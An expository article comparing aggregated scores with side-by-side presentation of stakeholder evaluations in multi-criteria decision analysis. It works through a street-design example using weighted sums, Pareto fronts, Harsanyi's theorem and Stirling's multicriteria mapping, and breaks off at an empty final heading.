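# Showing Stakeholder Disagreement or Combining It into One Score: The Arguments in Multi-Objective Decision Support

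## Decisions with several objectives and several stakeholders

Multi-objective decision support is the use of formal methods to help people choose between courses of action when several objectives conflict. Its users include governments comparing road routes, energy planners and conservation agencies. It is usually called multi-criteria decision analysis when an analyst compares a list of known options, and multi-objective optimization when there are so many options that a computer has to search for them. The British government published a manual on the subject for its officials in December 2000 and later reissued it, with newer information on software, as *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009).

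The objectives of a decision often conflict, and the people it affects usually judge the options differently. An analyst who has collected their judgements must either combine them into one score for each option or report them separately.

### A street with four designs

Suppose a city is choosing among four designs for rebuilding a street. It asks residents, shopkeepers and wheelchair users to score each design from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

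| Design | Residents | Shopkeepers | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each design is an *option*, one of the courses of action being compared. An *objective* is something an option can do better or worse on, such as cost or safety. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a general guide with some emphasis on public-sector decisions, recommends phrasing each objective as something to maximise or minimise and then attaching a measure to it. For a crisis response service, "maximise system performance" is measured by the number of calls the service can handle in an hour.

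A *stakeholder* is a person or group whom the decision affects and whose evaluation the analyst seeks, but usage varies. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, count everyone who takes part in the decision and anyone whom its outcome may affect. The Government Analysis Function also defines the term broadly, but its calculation includes only the preferences of a smaller group, the "decision stakeholders". The other stakeholders help to describe the problem and give expert advice.

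The table is an *evaluation table*, with one row for each option and one column for each stakeholder or objective. It does not yet rank the four designs.

### From a row of evaluations to one number

An *aggregation rule* is a formula or procedure that turns the evaluations in the table into a ranking of the options or into a *combined score*, a single number for each option. In symbols, let X be the set of options and let vᵢ(x) be the evaluation of option x in column i, with n columns in all. An aggregation rule that yields a score is then a function g:

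V(x) = g(v₁(x), v₂(x), …, vₙ(x)).

The commonest choice of g is the *weighted sum*, which multiplies each evaluation by a weight and adds the results:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. For design A this gives 8w₁ + 7w₂ + 1w₃, and whether A, B or C comes first depends on the weights.

A weighted sum allows *compensation*, meaning that a gain in one column makes up for a loss in another at a rate set by the weights. Other rules allow less of it. If each design's score is the lowest number in its row, for example, high ratings from shopkeepers cannot raise the score of a design that wheelchair users rate at 1. Bergup and colleagues therefore leave g open in their general formula. Because the choice of g can change the results considerably, they recommend checking it with the people who will decide.

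The scores and the weights in a weighted sum are both easy to get wrong. The scores should reflect how much an outcome is valued, which can differ from its physical measurement. In an example from the Government Analysis Function, raising a call centre's capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points on a 100-point scale of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. When setting weights, people who hear the word "safety" tend to give it a high weight, even if the options hardly differ in safety. The Government Analysis Function therefore tells analysts to use swing weighting, which means asking how much the step from the worst level to the best level on one criterion is worth compared with the same step on the others. The weighted sum also assumes that all the criteria can be measured on one common scale, which people who regard some values as *incommensurable* deny.

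### One person's objectives and several people's evaluations

The columns of an evaluation table can stand for two quite different things, and an analyst can combine either or both.

Take the residents' 8 for design A. A resident may care about noise, parking and a safe crossing for children, and may have traded these against one another before arriving at a score. That is a combination of several objectives within one person. Putting the residents' 8 together with the wheelchair users' 1 is a combination of several people's evaluations. (The column hides a combination of people too, since residents differ among themselves.)

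In a study of a German university, Bergup and colleagues predicted how options would perform separately from asking stakeholders for their preferences. They examined how Ruhr University Bochum, which used 209 gigawatt-hours of energy in 2019, might supply itself without carbon emissions in 2045. Interviews with 16 people produced a list of 11 measurable objectives, including investment costs, exposure to swings in energy prices and the number of lorry deliveries across the large campus. A computer model generated 691 options, and one table, the same for everyone, listed the predicted performance of each option on each objective. In a further round of interviews, 12 of the 16 people gave their preferences. Two of them answered jointly and were counted as one, which left 11 stakeholders, including representatives of students and staff, the state agency that owns the buildings, and a climate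 initiative. The utility providers had helped to draw up the objectives but did not take part in this round, so the evaluation did not include their preferences.

Each stakeholder's weights turn the shared table into one score per option for that stakeholder. The result is a new table, again of 691 rows and 11 columns, but the columns now stand for people. (That both counts come to 11 is a coincidence.) An analyst can stop there or go on to combine the columns of this table as well. With weighted sums at both stages, stakeholder s first arrives at

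Vₛ(x) = Σⱼ wₛⱼ vₛⱼ(x),

where vₛⱼ(x) is how s values the performance of option x on objective j, and wₛⱼ is the weight that s gives to that objective. Combining the stakeholders then takes another set of weights, uₛ:

V(x) = Σₛ uₛ Vₛ(x).

The two formulas look alike, but their weights have different meanings. The weights wₛⱼ describe how much of one objective a stakeholder would give up to get more of another, which an interviewer can ask that person about. The weights uₛ set how much each stakeholder counts, and they cannot be derived from any single stakeholder's answers about his or her own trade-offs.

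The same mathematics applies to decisions with several objectives and decisions with several stakeholders. Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, treat every objective as a voter and every option as a candidate, which lets them apply voting theory to engineering problems. The two kinds of decision differ in who bears the loss. A resident who accepts more noise in return for easier parking gets both the noise and the parking space, but if the shopkeepers' gain makes up for the wheelchair users' loss, the gain and the loss fall on different people.

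Standard methods assume a single decision maker, so a group has to adapt to use them. In *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM*, Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei (2023) describe three ways to do this, using terms that Belton and Pictet proposed in 1997. In *sharing*, the members talk until they agree on one set of preferences and can be treated as one decision maker. In *comparing*, the members keep their preferences separate and use them to negotiate. In *aggregating*, the analyst computes a set of preferences for the group without further negotiation. Mohammadi and colleagues prefer agreement where a group can reach it, and treat aggregating as the fallback when it cannot or when there are too many participants to talk, as with the citizens of a town.

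The analyst can merge the members' raw answers to questions such as "How many times more important is access than parking?" and calculate one set of weights from the result. Alternatively, the analyst can calculate a set of weights for each member and average those.

Mohammadi and colleagues list three reasons why members of a group can disagree: they lack information, they have misunderstood one another or seen only part of the problem, or they hold different values. More facts and good discussion may resolve the first two kinds of disagreement, but not necessarily the third.

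### Dominated options and the Pareto front

Some comparisons need no weights at all. B scores 6 in every column of the street table and D scores 5, so all three groups prefer B to D. D is a *dominated option*: some other option matches it in every column and beats it in at least one. In symbols, y dominates x if

vᵢ(y) ≥ vᵢ(x) for every column i, and vⱼ(y) > vⱼ(x) for at least one column j.

The *Pareto front*, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of options that no other option dominates:

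P = {x in X : no y in X dominates x}.

Comparing the remaining designs in pairs gives the Pareto front for the street. A scores higher than B with residents and shopkeepers but lower with wheelchair users. A scores higher than C with residents but lower with the other two groups. B scores higher than C with residents and wheelchair users but lower with shopkeepers. D cannot dominate any of them, since it scores below B with every group, below A with residents and below C with shopkeepers. The Pareto front therefore consists of A, B and C.

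The best scores in each column of the front make up what *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) and other work in the field call the ideal point. Here it is (8, 9, 6), which no design achieves. The worst scores in each column make up the nadir point, (4, 6, 1). On each objective, every design on the front scores within the range set by these two points.

Discarding a dominated option is safe only when the table has a column for everything that matters. The Government Analysis Function works through a fictional choice between six options for a crisis response centre and finds that two of them, A and E, are dominated. It warns against eliminating them yet because the table leaves out cost. In the street example, if D were by far the cheapest design and the city added a column for cost, B would no longer dominate D, and D would return to the front. Fronts tend to grow as analysts add objectives or stakeholders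 because each new column gives a dominated option another chance to outperform the options that dominate it.

### Before, after or during the search

Moving from any option on the front to another makes at least one column worse, so choosing among A, B and C requires preferences about which columns matter more. Dujardin and Chadès (2016), in *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method*, sort the methods by when these preferences enter.

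A decision maker can state preferences before the search for options begins by fixing an aggregation rule and its weights. The computer then looks for the option with the highest combined score, which is convenient because it has only one quantity to maximise. Cost-benefit analysis, which expresses every gain and loss in money, is an example, and Dujardin and Chadès think it is probably the most used approach of this type in conservation. They object that the decision maker helps to define the problem and then receives a finished answer. Ceyhan, who works on such problems for a food delivery company, objects on practical grounds that managers describe what they want in words, and that even when they supply weights, the units and scales of the objectives affect the results.

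Decision-makers can also apply their preferences after the search. The computer finds or approximates the Pareto front, and someone then chooses from it. Boehmer and Wittmann treat this as a standard approach, though they note that real fronts are often too large for a person to take in. Dujardin and Chadès put the practical limit at about three objectives, beyond which a front becomes hard to compute, draw and analyse.

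Interactive methods collect preferences during the search. The computer proposes an option, the decision maker responds, and the computer searches again. The form of the response varies by method. Ceyhan's survey starts in the early 1970s with STEM, in which the decision maker reviews a compromise and names an objective that could be relaxed. The Zionts–Wallenius method of 1976 infers weights from the decision maker's choices between pairs of options. In NIMBUS, a later method, the decision maker sorts the objectives into those to improve, those to hold steady and those that may get worse. Ceyhan's own system uses a language model to translate requests in ordinary English into settings for the optimization software.

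The reference point method, which Dujardin and Chadès recommend, lets a planner express priorities between groups by setting a target in each column, without naming weights. The computer then finds the option whose worst shortfall is smallest, with each shortfall divided by the spread of scores in its column. Suppose a planner sets targets of (7, 7, 5) for the street. B misses the targets for residents and shopkeepers by 1 point each, and the scores in those columns spread over 4 points, so its worst shortfall is one quarter. The worst shortfall is four fifths for A (wheelchair users), three quarters for C (residents) and one half for D, so the method proposes B. If the planner changes the targets to (8, 7, 3), the worst shortfall is two fifths for A and one half for B, and the method proposes A.

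Actual projects can collect preferences both before and after the search. In Bochum, the stakeholders named their objectives before the search, and the researchers used these to steer the computer towards options that differed in ways people cared about. The weights came after the search had produced the 691 options.

In all these schemes, "the decision maker" may be one person or many. Dujardin and Chadès allow it to be a group, or any entity that can state preferences. In the street example, the planner who sets the targets, the councillor who picks from the Pareto front and the analyst who fixes the weights may be three different people, and there may be no wheelchair user among them.

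The dispute begins once D is ruled out. Advocates of a combined score argue that any choice between A, B and C weighs the three groups against one another, and that an explicit rule does this more consistently and openly than unaided judgement. Advocates of *side-by-side presentation*, which reports each stakeholder's evaluation separately and without a combined score, argue that the people accountable for the decision should do the weighing, and that they need to see who gains and who loses before they do.

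## The case for ending with one score

The case for a combined score starts with the need to choose one option. In the street example, the city can build only one of the three remaining designs. *Solving Highly Constrained Multi-Objective Decision Problems with Preference-Guided Metaheuristics* (Timp, Yorke-Smith and Wolfert, 2026) makes the same point about routing vehicles and assigning ships to offshore projects, where the people in charge need one plan they can carry out rather than a set of interesting alternatives. But a council can also pick a design by voting or bargaining, without computing a number for each. Supporters of the score therefore need a reason to base the choice on a sum, and the best-known one comes from the economist John Harsanyi.

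### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a weighted sum from premises that do not mention adding people's evaluations together. They concern *lotteries*, meaning options with several possible outcomes, each with a known probability. A street design is a lottery if there is a 30 per cent chance that the builders will hit an old sewer and have to narrow the pavement. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the premises as follows:

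1. Each individual ranks lotteries rationally.
2. The group, or an observer judging on its behalf, also ranks lotteries rationally.
3. The group respects unanimous preference. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

"Rationally" means according to expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists its four axioms. A rational person can compare any two lotteries, and if she prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, she prefers the first to the third. Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both does not reverse her preference. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Anyone who satisfies the axioms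 ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

From the three premises it follows that the group's utility W is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where every weight aᵢ is positive and the constant b makes no difference to the ranking.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why with an example of two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. Each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. An apple has utility a for Ann if she is indifferent between it and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and otherwise a coconut. A strawberry's utility for Bob, s, is defined the same way. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. The problem is to find V(apple, strawberry), the group's utility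 when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

Consider two ways of using a coin toss. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Either way Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so both are indifferent, and by the third premise the group is too. Since the group ranks lotteries by expected utility,

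½V(apple, strawberry) + ½ · 0 = ½V(apple, coconut) + ½V(coconut, strawberry),

and so V(apple, strawberry) = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry).

Now fix Bob's outcome at a coconut. Only Ann has anything at stake, so the group must agree with her that an apple is as good as a chance a of a banana. If w is the group's utility when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, then V(apple, coconut) = wa. The same reasoning for Bob gives V(coconut, strawberry) = vs, where v is the group's utility when he gets the banana and she the coconut. Therefore

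V(apple, strawberry) = wa + vs.

If both get bananas, a, s and V are all 1, so w and v add up to 1, like the weights in the street example.

An egalitarian will object to the coin toss. In the first lottery, either Ann and Bob both get a coconut or neither does, while in the second exactly one of them gets one. Someone who values equality for its own sake can prefer the first lottery even though Ann and Bob are both indifferent. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that this is a principled reason to reject the third premise for lotteries. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that a group that overrides the indifference of all its members serves none of them. That answer is more convincing before the toss than after it, when only one of them has a coconut.

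The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato consider people who form their own. If two such people value the outcomes differently but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of options, the premises can all hold only if their probabilities are identical. Residents and wheelchair users may well disagree about how likely an accident is on a street without kerbs. An analyst can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same forecasts, as the Bochum researchers did with their single table of predicted performance, and asking people only for their values. But then the wheelchair users' own view of the danger no longer counts.

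The economist Amartya Sen doubted that the numbers in the sum measure how well off people are. Someone might prefer $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Mongin and Pivato point out that saying her utility rises more over the first $500 than over the second only redescribes her choice. The second $500 might do less for her, or she might dislike gambling. Greaves considers the dispute largely verbal, because "well-being" had no exact scale until decision theory offered one. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi more directly. They start from a ranking of riskless options by the sum of people's utilities and prove that an observer who obeys Harsanyi's premises must use a weighted version of that sum.

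Sen's doubt matters in practice for the street example, where the three groups rated the designs from 0 to 10 and nobody asked them about lotteries. Harsanyi's theorem is about adding utilities, so it justifies adding these ratings only if they track utilities.

### What the weights decide

Harsanyi's premises do not determine the weights. Greaves accepts the criticism that they support at most a weighted utilitarianism, in which some people may count for more than others. The weights also mean little by themselves, since doubling Ann's utilities and halving her weight leaves every ranking unchanged. Calling Ann's and Bob's weights equal requires comparing a unit of her utility with a unit of his, and whether anyone can do that is a separate dispute.

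Suppose 60 per cent of the people who use the street are residents, 30 per cent are shopkeepers and 10 per cent are wheelchair users, and nobody belongs to two groups. The city could weight the groups equally or by population. With population weights, A scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.0, and the other totals are calculated the same way.

| Design | Population weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Equal weights (⅓ each) |
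|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 5.33 |
| B | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 5.5 | 5.67 |
| D | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A ranks first in the first column and third in the second, although the evaluations are the same in both. If residents keep twice the weight of shopkeepers, A beats B as long as the wheelchair users' weight is below 0.25. C can win only if the shopkeepers' weight is above 0.4. D never wins, because it scores one point less than B whatever the weights.

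Population weights count every person equally. Harsanyi's second argument, the impartial observer theorem, favours them. He imagined someone ranking the options as if she had an equal chance of turning out to be any member of society. She would rank them by the average of everyone's utilities, so a group's weight would be its share of the population. Mongin and Pivato object that an observer who does not know who she will be need not treat all the possibilities as equally likely, and observers with different probabilities will arrive at different weights.

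Equal weights count every group equally, so in this street one wheelchair user counts for as much as six residents. A defender might justify this by saying that losing the use of a street is worse than finding it a little noisier. Ideally, the scores would already reflect that difference in the size of the loss. If a scale from 0 to 10 is too crude for that, the weights end up reflecting both the size of the loss and the standing of the group, and nobody can tell how much each contributes to a weight of 0.33.

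### Keeney and Raiffa's group value function

In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa treat the weights as something a person has to judge. They imagine a decision maker who acts for the group and whose objectives are the satisfaction of each member. Each member's evaluation is then one criterion, as cost or noise would be in an ordinary decision. The analyst can ask this decision maker how many points of the residents' satisfaction she would give up to raise the wheelchair users' from 1 to 6. Enough answers of this kind fix the weights uₛ in the formula V(x) = Σₛ uₛVₛ(x). These weights are one person's judgement of how much each group matters, and the groups may reject it.

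A sum can represent her judgements about three or more groups only if they also meet certain conditions, mainly *mutual preferential independence*, which means that the trade-offs she accepts among any of the groups do not depend on how the remaining groups fare. Suppose she wants the smallest gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, and uses totals only to break ties. She is choosing between giving residents 8 and shopkeepers 5, or residents 5 and shopkeepers 7. If wheelchair users score 8 under both options, the gap is 3 either way, and she picks the first option for its higher total. If they score 1 under both, the gap is 7 under the first and 6 under the second, so she picks the second. No weighted sum can reproduce this switch, because the wheelchair users' score adds the same amount to both options and so cannot change which one ranks higher.

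Adding up one person's objectives requires the same independence. A resident would give up more parking spaces for a pedestrian crossing on a street open to cars than on one closed to them, where a crossing is useless. Analysts usually deal with this by redefining the objectives. Here they might replace "crossing" and "traffic" with "risk to children on foot".

When outcomes are uncertain, a sum needs something stronger. The decision maker must care only about each group's own chances, and not about whether the groups win and lose together, which is the point at issue in Ann and Bob's coin toss. Keeney and Raiffa also allow a weaker condition, which adds a product to the sum. For two people it gives

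V = wa + vs + (1 − w − v)as.

If w and v are both 0.3 and the prizes are bananas, a coin flip between both getting bananas and both getting coconuts is worth 0.5, while a coin flip for the only banana is worth 0.3. An egalitarian can therefore have a single score if she gives up Harsanyi's third premise and the plain weighted sum that follows from it.

### Why a Pareto front does not choose

A group of design engineers at Delft University of Technology and Boskalis, a Dutch marine contractor, has argued most forcefully for one score in 2026. Wolfert (2026) argues in *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making* that Pareto optimality filters options but gives no basis for choosing among those that remain. He concludes that preferences must be used at some point, and that they should guide the search from the start.

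In Wolfert's method, each stakeholder draws a curve for each measure of performance, showing how desirable each level is on a scale from 0 to 100. Each stakeholder also gives the measures weights that add up to 1. The analyst multiplies these weights by the stakeholder's own weight in the group, so someone still has to decide how much each stakeholder counts. Boskalis has used the method to assign a fleet of about 30 vessels to projects. In a simplified version of that problem, the operations team gives cost a weight of 0.9 and total duration 0.1, while the commercial team gives cost 0.2 and duration 0.8. If the two teams count equally, the operations team's curves for cost and duration have weights of 0.45 and 0.05 in the total score, and the commercial team's have weights of 0.10 and 0.40.

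The teams also disagree about how long projects should take. The commercial team wants them to finish sooner because that brings in more revenue, while the operations team prefers them to take longer because it considers that safer. A Pareto filter on duration has to treat either shorter or longer as better, and neither is right for every team.

In *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, Özer and Wolfert (2026) tested whether keeping only the options on a Pareto front can discard the best one. They constructed six problems, each with two performance measures and one or two stakeholders. For each problem, they computed four Pareto fronts, one for every combination of "more is better" and "less is better" on the two measures. In three of the six problems, the option with the highest aggregated preference was not on any of the four fronts.

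A street design can illustrate one of these three. Suppose residents want the lowest cost and about 20 parking spaces, because fewer are inconvenient and more attract traffic. Suppose also that any number of spaces from 0 to 40 is possible at any cost in the range. Their favourite is the cheapest design with 20 spaces, but it is dominated by the cheapest design with 40 if the filter treats more spaces as better, or by the cheapest with none if it treats fewer as better. In another of the three, two stakeholders have opposite preferences on the same measure, but their preference curves bend so that the combined preference peaks in the middle, at a compromise that no front contains.

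Özer and Wolfert claim only that such losses are possible, not that they are common. Their result depends on filtering options by raw performance. The problem disappears if the columns hold people's preference scores. An option that dominates another also has a higher total under any positive weights, so the option with the highest total can never be dominated. The columns of the street table hold such scores, so striking out D could not have removed the winner. The six problems do show that an analyst should not discard options by cost or number of parking spaces before asking people what they want.

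Timp and colleagues tested a search guided by the combined preference score on benchmark problems in routing, ship scheduling and constrained optimisation. It did better than the rival methods when stakeholders' preferences conflicted, and its lead shrank when they agreed. But the tests also used combined preference scores to judge the results. They therefore show that the method is good at finding solutions with good combined scores, which is useful to someone who already accepts the score but doesn't give anyone a reason to accept it.

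### Measured preferences and raw quantities

The same group holds that most existing scores are invalid. In *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, Wolfert (2026) describes an analyst choosing between two jobs, with a weight of 0.6 on growth opportunities and 0.4 on salary. Job A rates 15 for growth and pays 50,000, and job B rates 20 and pays 45,000. Adding the weighted figures gives A 20,009 and B 18,012. If the analyst writes the salaries in thousands, A gets 29 and B gets 30, so B now appears better even though neither job has changed.

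Wolfert builds on the preference function modelling of Jonathan Barzilai, a theory of when numbers that stand for preferences can enter into arithmetic. He sets four conditions for a valid score:

1. Only differences between preference scores carry meaning. Like temperatures in Celsius, the scores have no natural zero.
2. All criteria share a unit, so that no column dominates merely because its numbers are spread more widely.
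3. All criteria share a reference point from which to measure the differences.
4. Two sets of numbers that express the same preferences lead to the same ranking.

To meet them he standardises each column. With pᵢⱼ as the preference score of option i on criterion j, and μⱼ and σⱼ as the mean and standard deviation of that column,

zᵢⱼ = (pᵢⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ, and the total is Pᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ.

For the jobs, this gives A −0.2 and B 0.2, whatever currency or unit the salary is in. Wolfert argues that no other form of aggregation is admissible.

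The job example shows a flaw in a practice that the standard guides already warn against. If analysts use value scores and swing weights, as the Government Analysis Function recommends, changing the units makes no difference. Wolfert also rejects ordinary weighted averages of 0–100 preference scores because stretching one column of scores can change the winner. That is true if the weights stay fixed, but an analyst who asked what a particular step in the scores was worth would adjust the weight when the step changed, and the ranking would stay the same.

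Standardising also has a drawback, since the mean and standard deviation depend on which options are on the list. With equal weights, Wolfert's formula gives the four street designs totals of 0.24 for B, 0.11 for C, 0.03 for A and −0.39 for D. If D, which every group likes less than B, is removed, the totals become 0.09 for C, 0.02 for B and −0.11 for A. The city then builds C instead of B, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. Removing D narrows the spread of the shopkeepers' scores, which makes C's lead there count for more, and widens the spread in the two columns where B is ahead.

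Wolfert holds that preferences exist only as comparisons between the options at hand, and would presumably expect totals to change when the list of options changes. Timp and colleagues encounter the same dependence in their searches and handle it by including the best option found so far in each new pool. In a public decision, this dependence is a serious weakness, because whoever draws up the list could change the winner by adding or dropping a design that could not itself win. The plain totals in the table above do not depend on the list. With equal weights, B has 6.0 and C has 5.67, with or without D.

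### Published weights and like cases

Supporters also argue that people can inspect and contest stated weights. If the city publishes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an association of wheelchair users can ask where the 0.1 came from. It can also work out that a weight above 0.25 would have led to B, if residents still had twice the shopkeepers' weight. The association would find it much harder to challenge a council that picked A after an evening's discussion, even though that choice also implies something about the weights.

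An official who has seen the evaluations and wants A can look for weights that produce it and then present them as population shares. Publishing the weights would not reveal the motive for choosing them. Fixing the weights before anyone sees the scores would help, but it conflicts with good practice, because people can say how much the step from worst to best is worth only once they know what the worst and the best are. The city could still settle how much each group counts before the groups hand in their ratings, as long as it has first agreed what 0 and 10 stand for.

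The last argument is that a rule treats like cases alike. Two streets with the same evaluations get the same design, whether or not a councillor lives on one of them. But those streets can still differ in something the evaluations leave out, such as one being the only level route to a hospital. A fixed rule also repeats its mistakes. If 0.1 is too little for wheelchair users on this street, it is too little on every street with the same pattern of scores, and wheelchair users lose each time.

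## The case for reporting each stakeholder's evaluation separately

A city that publishes its weights still announces one design as the best. Anyone who reads only the announcement will not learn that other defensible weights would have favored a different design. In *Keep it complex*, the science policy researcher Andy Stirling (2010) objects to presenting a single answer in this way. He writes about scientific advice to governments, which he thinks should be "plural and conditional", meaning that it should set out several reasonable readings of the evidence and state the assumptions and values on which each depends.

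For the street, a single recommendation would be "build A". Plural and conditional advice would be that A is best if every user counts equally, B is best if the three groups count equally, and C can be best only if shopkeepers carry more than 0.4 of the total weight. Both use the same arithmetic, but the conditional advice requires the council to say which condition it accepts.

### Why one answer hides its assumptions

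Stirling builds on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can measure how likely each outcome is, and uncertainty, where they cannot. He adds *ambiguity*, where experts disagree about which options, harms or benefits to consider, and *ignorance*, where nobody has thought of the outcome that will matter. He accepts single calculated answers for well-understood risks such as everyday road safety. Elsewhere the evidence leaves several answers open, so a committee that gives only one has had to make assumptions that its conclusion does not reveal.

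His main evidence comes from energy policy. He brings together 63 studies that estimate the economic cost of the damage energy technologies do to health and the environment. Many report little or no uncertainty, so each looks conclusive by itself. But the studies' estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, and a government could use them to support almost any ranking of the technologies.

If some of the 63 studies include a kind of damage that others leave out, their average matches nobody's view of what should count. A supporter of combined scores might propose publishing the average with a wide margin of error, which would make sense if the studies were all imprecise measurements of the same thing.

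Cost-benefit analysis has an assumption of this kind built in, as the economist Giuseppe Munda (2017) explains in *On the use of Cost-Benefit Analysis and Multi-Criteria Evaluation*. The method measures how strongly people want something by how much they would pay for it. A rich resident may offer more for a parking space than a poor one can offer for a safe crossing, even if the crossing matters more to the poor resident than the space does to the rich one. Analysts can correct for this by weighting social groups differently, but they have no neutral way to set the weights. If they use no weights, they implicitly accept the existing distribution of income as the best one. A total in euros does not show whether they used weights.

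Stirling also appeals to the theory of rational choice, which he says cannot guarantee a unique answer when people disagree about what matters. In the street table, two of the three groups prefer A to B (residents and shopkeepers), two prefer B to C (residents and wheelchair users), and two prefer C to A (shopkeepers and wheelchair users). Majority preference is therefore circular, and if the council votes on two designs at a time, the order of the votes decides the winner. Stirling concludes that a definitive "science-based" decision is a contradiction in terms, which is too strong. A weighted sum avoids this circularity because it also uses how much each group prefers one design to another. But it requires comparable scores across groups and a choice of weights, and people can reasonably dispute both.

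### Which is easier to manipulate

In Stirling's experience, single definitive answers are the most vulnerable to political pressure. An official who wants a particular result has only one conclusion to influence, and can then present the decision as scientifically necessary. If the experts report several views with their reasons, the official has to suppress one or choose among them openly.

Stirling draws on the British government's 2003 scientific review of genetically modified (GM) crops, in which he took part. The review discussed gaps in knowledge and divergent views, and gave "neither a red nor a green light" to the technology. Stirling recalls that supporters and critics worked together more easily because neither side had to win. According to him, the minutes also record covert attempts to damage his career. This is one participant's account of one review, so it cannot show how often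 plural advice resists pressure. An official can also exploit plural advice by choosing the most convenient view and citing the experts who hold it. Stirling grants that such advice is not immune to pressure, and claims only that it makes the pressure easier to see.

Stakeholders can manipulate a combined score too. With equal weights, B has the highest combined score for the street, 6.0. If the residents want A and know the rule, they can report 0 for both B and C instead of 6 and 4. The combined scores become 5.33 for A, 4.0 for B and 4.33 for C, and the city builds A. In a side-by-side presentation, the same exaggeration changes only the residents' column. It may still sway a councillor, but she can see that the zeros came from the residents and ask about them.

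### Multicriteria mapping

Stirling developed *multicriteria mapping* to produce plural and conditional advice in practice. Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, describe its current form. A researcher usually interviews one participant at a time for two to three hours, in five steps:

1. The researcher presents core options that every participant has to assess, and the participant can add others.
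2. The participant defines the criteria. Some of these can be *principles*, which the participant refuses to trade against anything else. An option that violates a principle is unacceptable however well it does otherwise.
3. The participant gives each option two scores on each criterion, one under pessimistic and one under optimistic assumptions, and explains the assumptions.
4. The participant gives each criterion a swing weight.
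5. The participant looks at the resulting ranking and revises earlier answers until it is a fair picture of his or her view.

The software rescales the scores on each criterion so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If pⱼ(x) is the score of option x on criterion j, the calculation is

vⱼ(x) = (pⱼ(x) − minⱼ) / (maxⱼ − minⱼ).

It then computes the participant's weighted sum twice, once with the pessimistic scores and once with the optimistic ones, so each option gets a range of totals. Suppose one wheelchair user judges the street designs by ease of crossing and accessible parking, and gives crossing three times the weight of parking.

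| Design | Ease of crossing (weight 0.75) | Accessible parking (weight 0.25) | Combined score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10–18 | 30–35 | 0–10 |
| B | 50–90 | 35–60 | 40–90 |
| C | 42–58 | 70–80 | 50–70 |

B's crossing is excellent if delivery vans keep off it and mediocre if they park across it. This participant therefore ranks B first on optimistic assumptions and C first on pessimistic ones. The midpoints, 65 for B and 60 for C, would have put B ahead without showing that the ranking depends on where the vans park.

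The method uses a weighted sum, but only within one person's evaluation. The rescaled scores, like Wolfert's standardised scores, depend on which options are listed. Coburn and colleagues rely on participants to notice when a ranking looks wrong and adjust the weights.

After the interviews, the analyst combines scores a second time by sorting participants into groups called perspectives. A decision maker can view a separate chart for each perspective. For each option, a thin line runs from the group's lowest pessimistic score to its highest optimistic score, and a thicker bar runs from the mean pessimistic score to the mean optimistic score. Coburn and colleagues warn that these means can exaggerate how much a group agrees. The chart also shows how many participants ruled out an option on principle, with their reasons underneath. The STEPS Centre, a research centre at the University of Sussex,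 cautions that the method can mislead if researchers collect the numbers quickly and superficially.

The software can put all participants into a single group and calculate overall means. Coburn and colleagues permit this but advise caution, since counting all participants equally is only one of many reasonable choices. Such a mean may also give a rare view as much weight as a common one, because the researchers recruit participants to cover the range of views.

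In 1999 Stirling and colleagues used the method to study how leading scientific advisers saw GM crops, with funding from the consumer goods company Unilever. They presented the results as a map of how the ranking of the options changed with the adviser's perspective. Civil servants told Stirling that this would be "absolutely no use" in making policy. But the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed the map and liked having the alternative perspectives set out for each option. Stirling concludes that the resistance came from the people around the decision maker. Mowlam's reaction shows that a minister can find such a map useful, but not that it improved her decision.

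### Social multi-criteria evaluation

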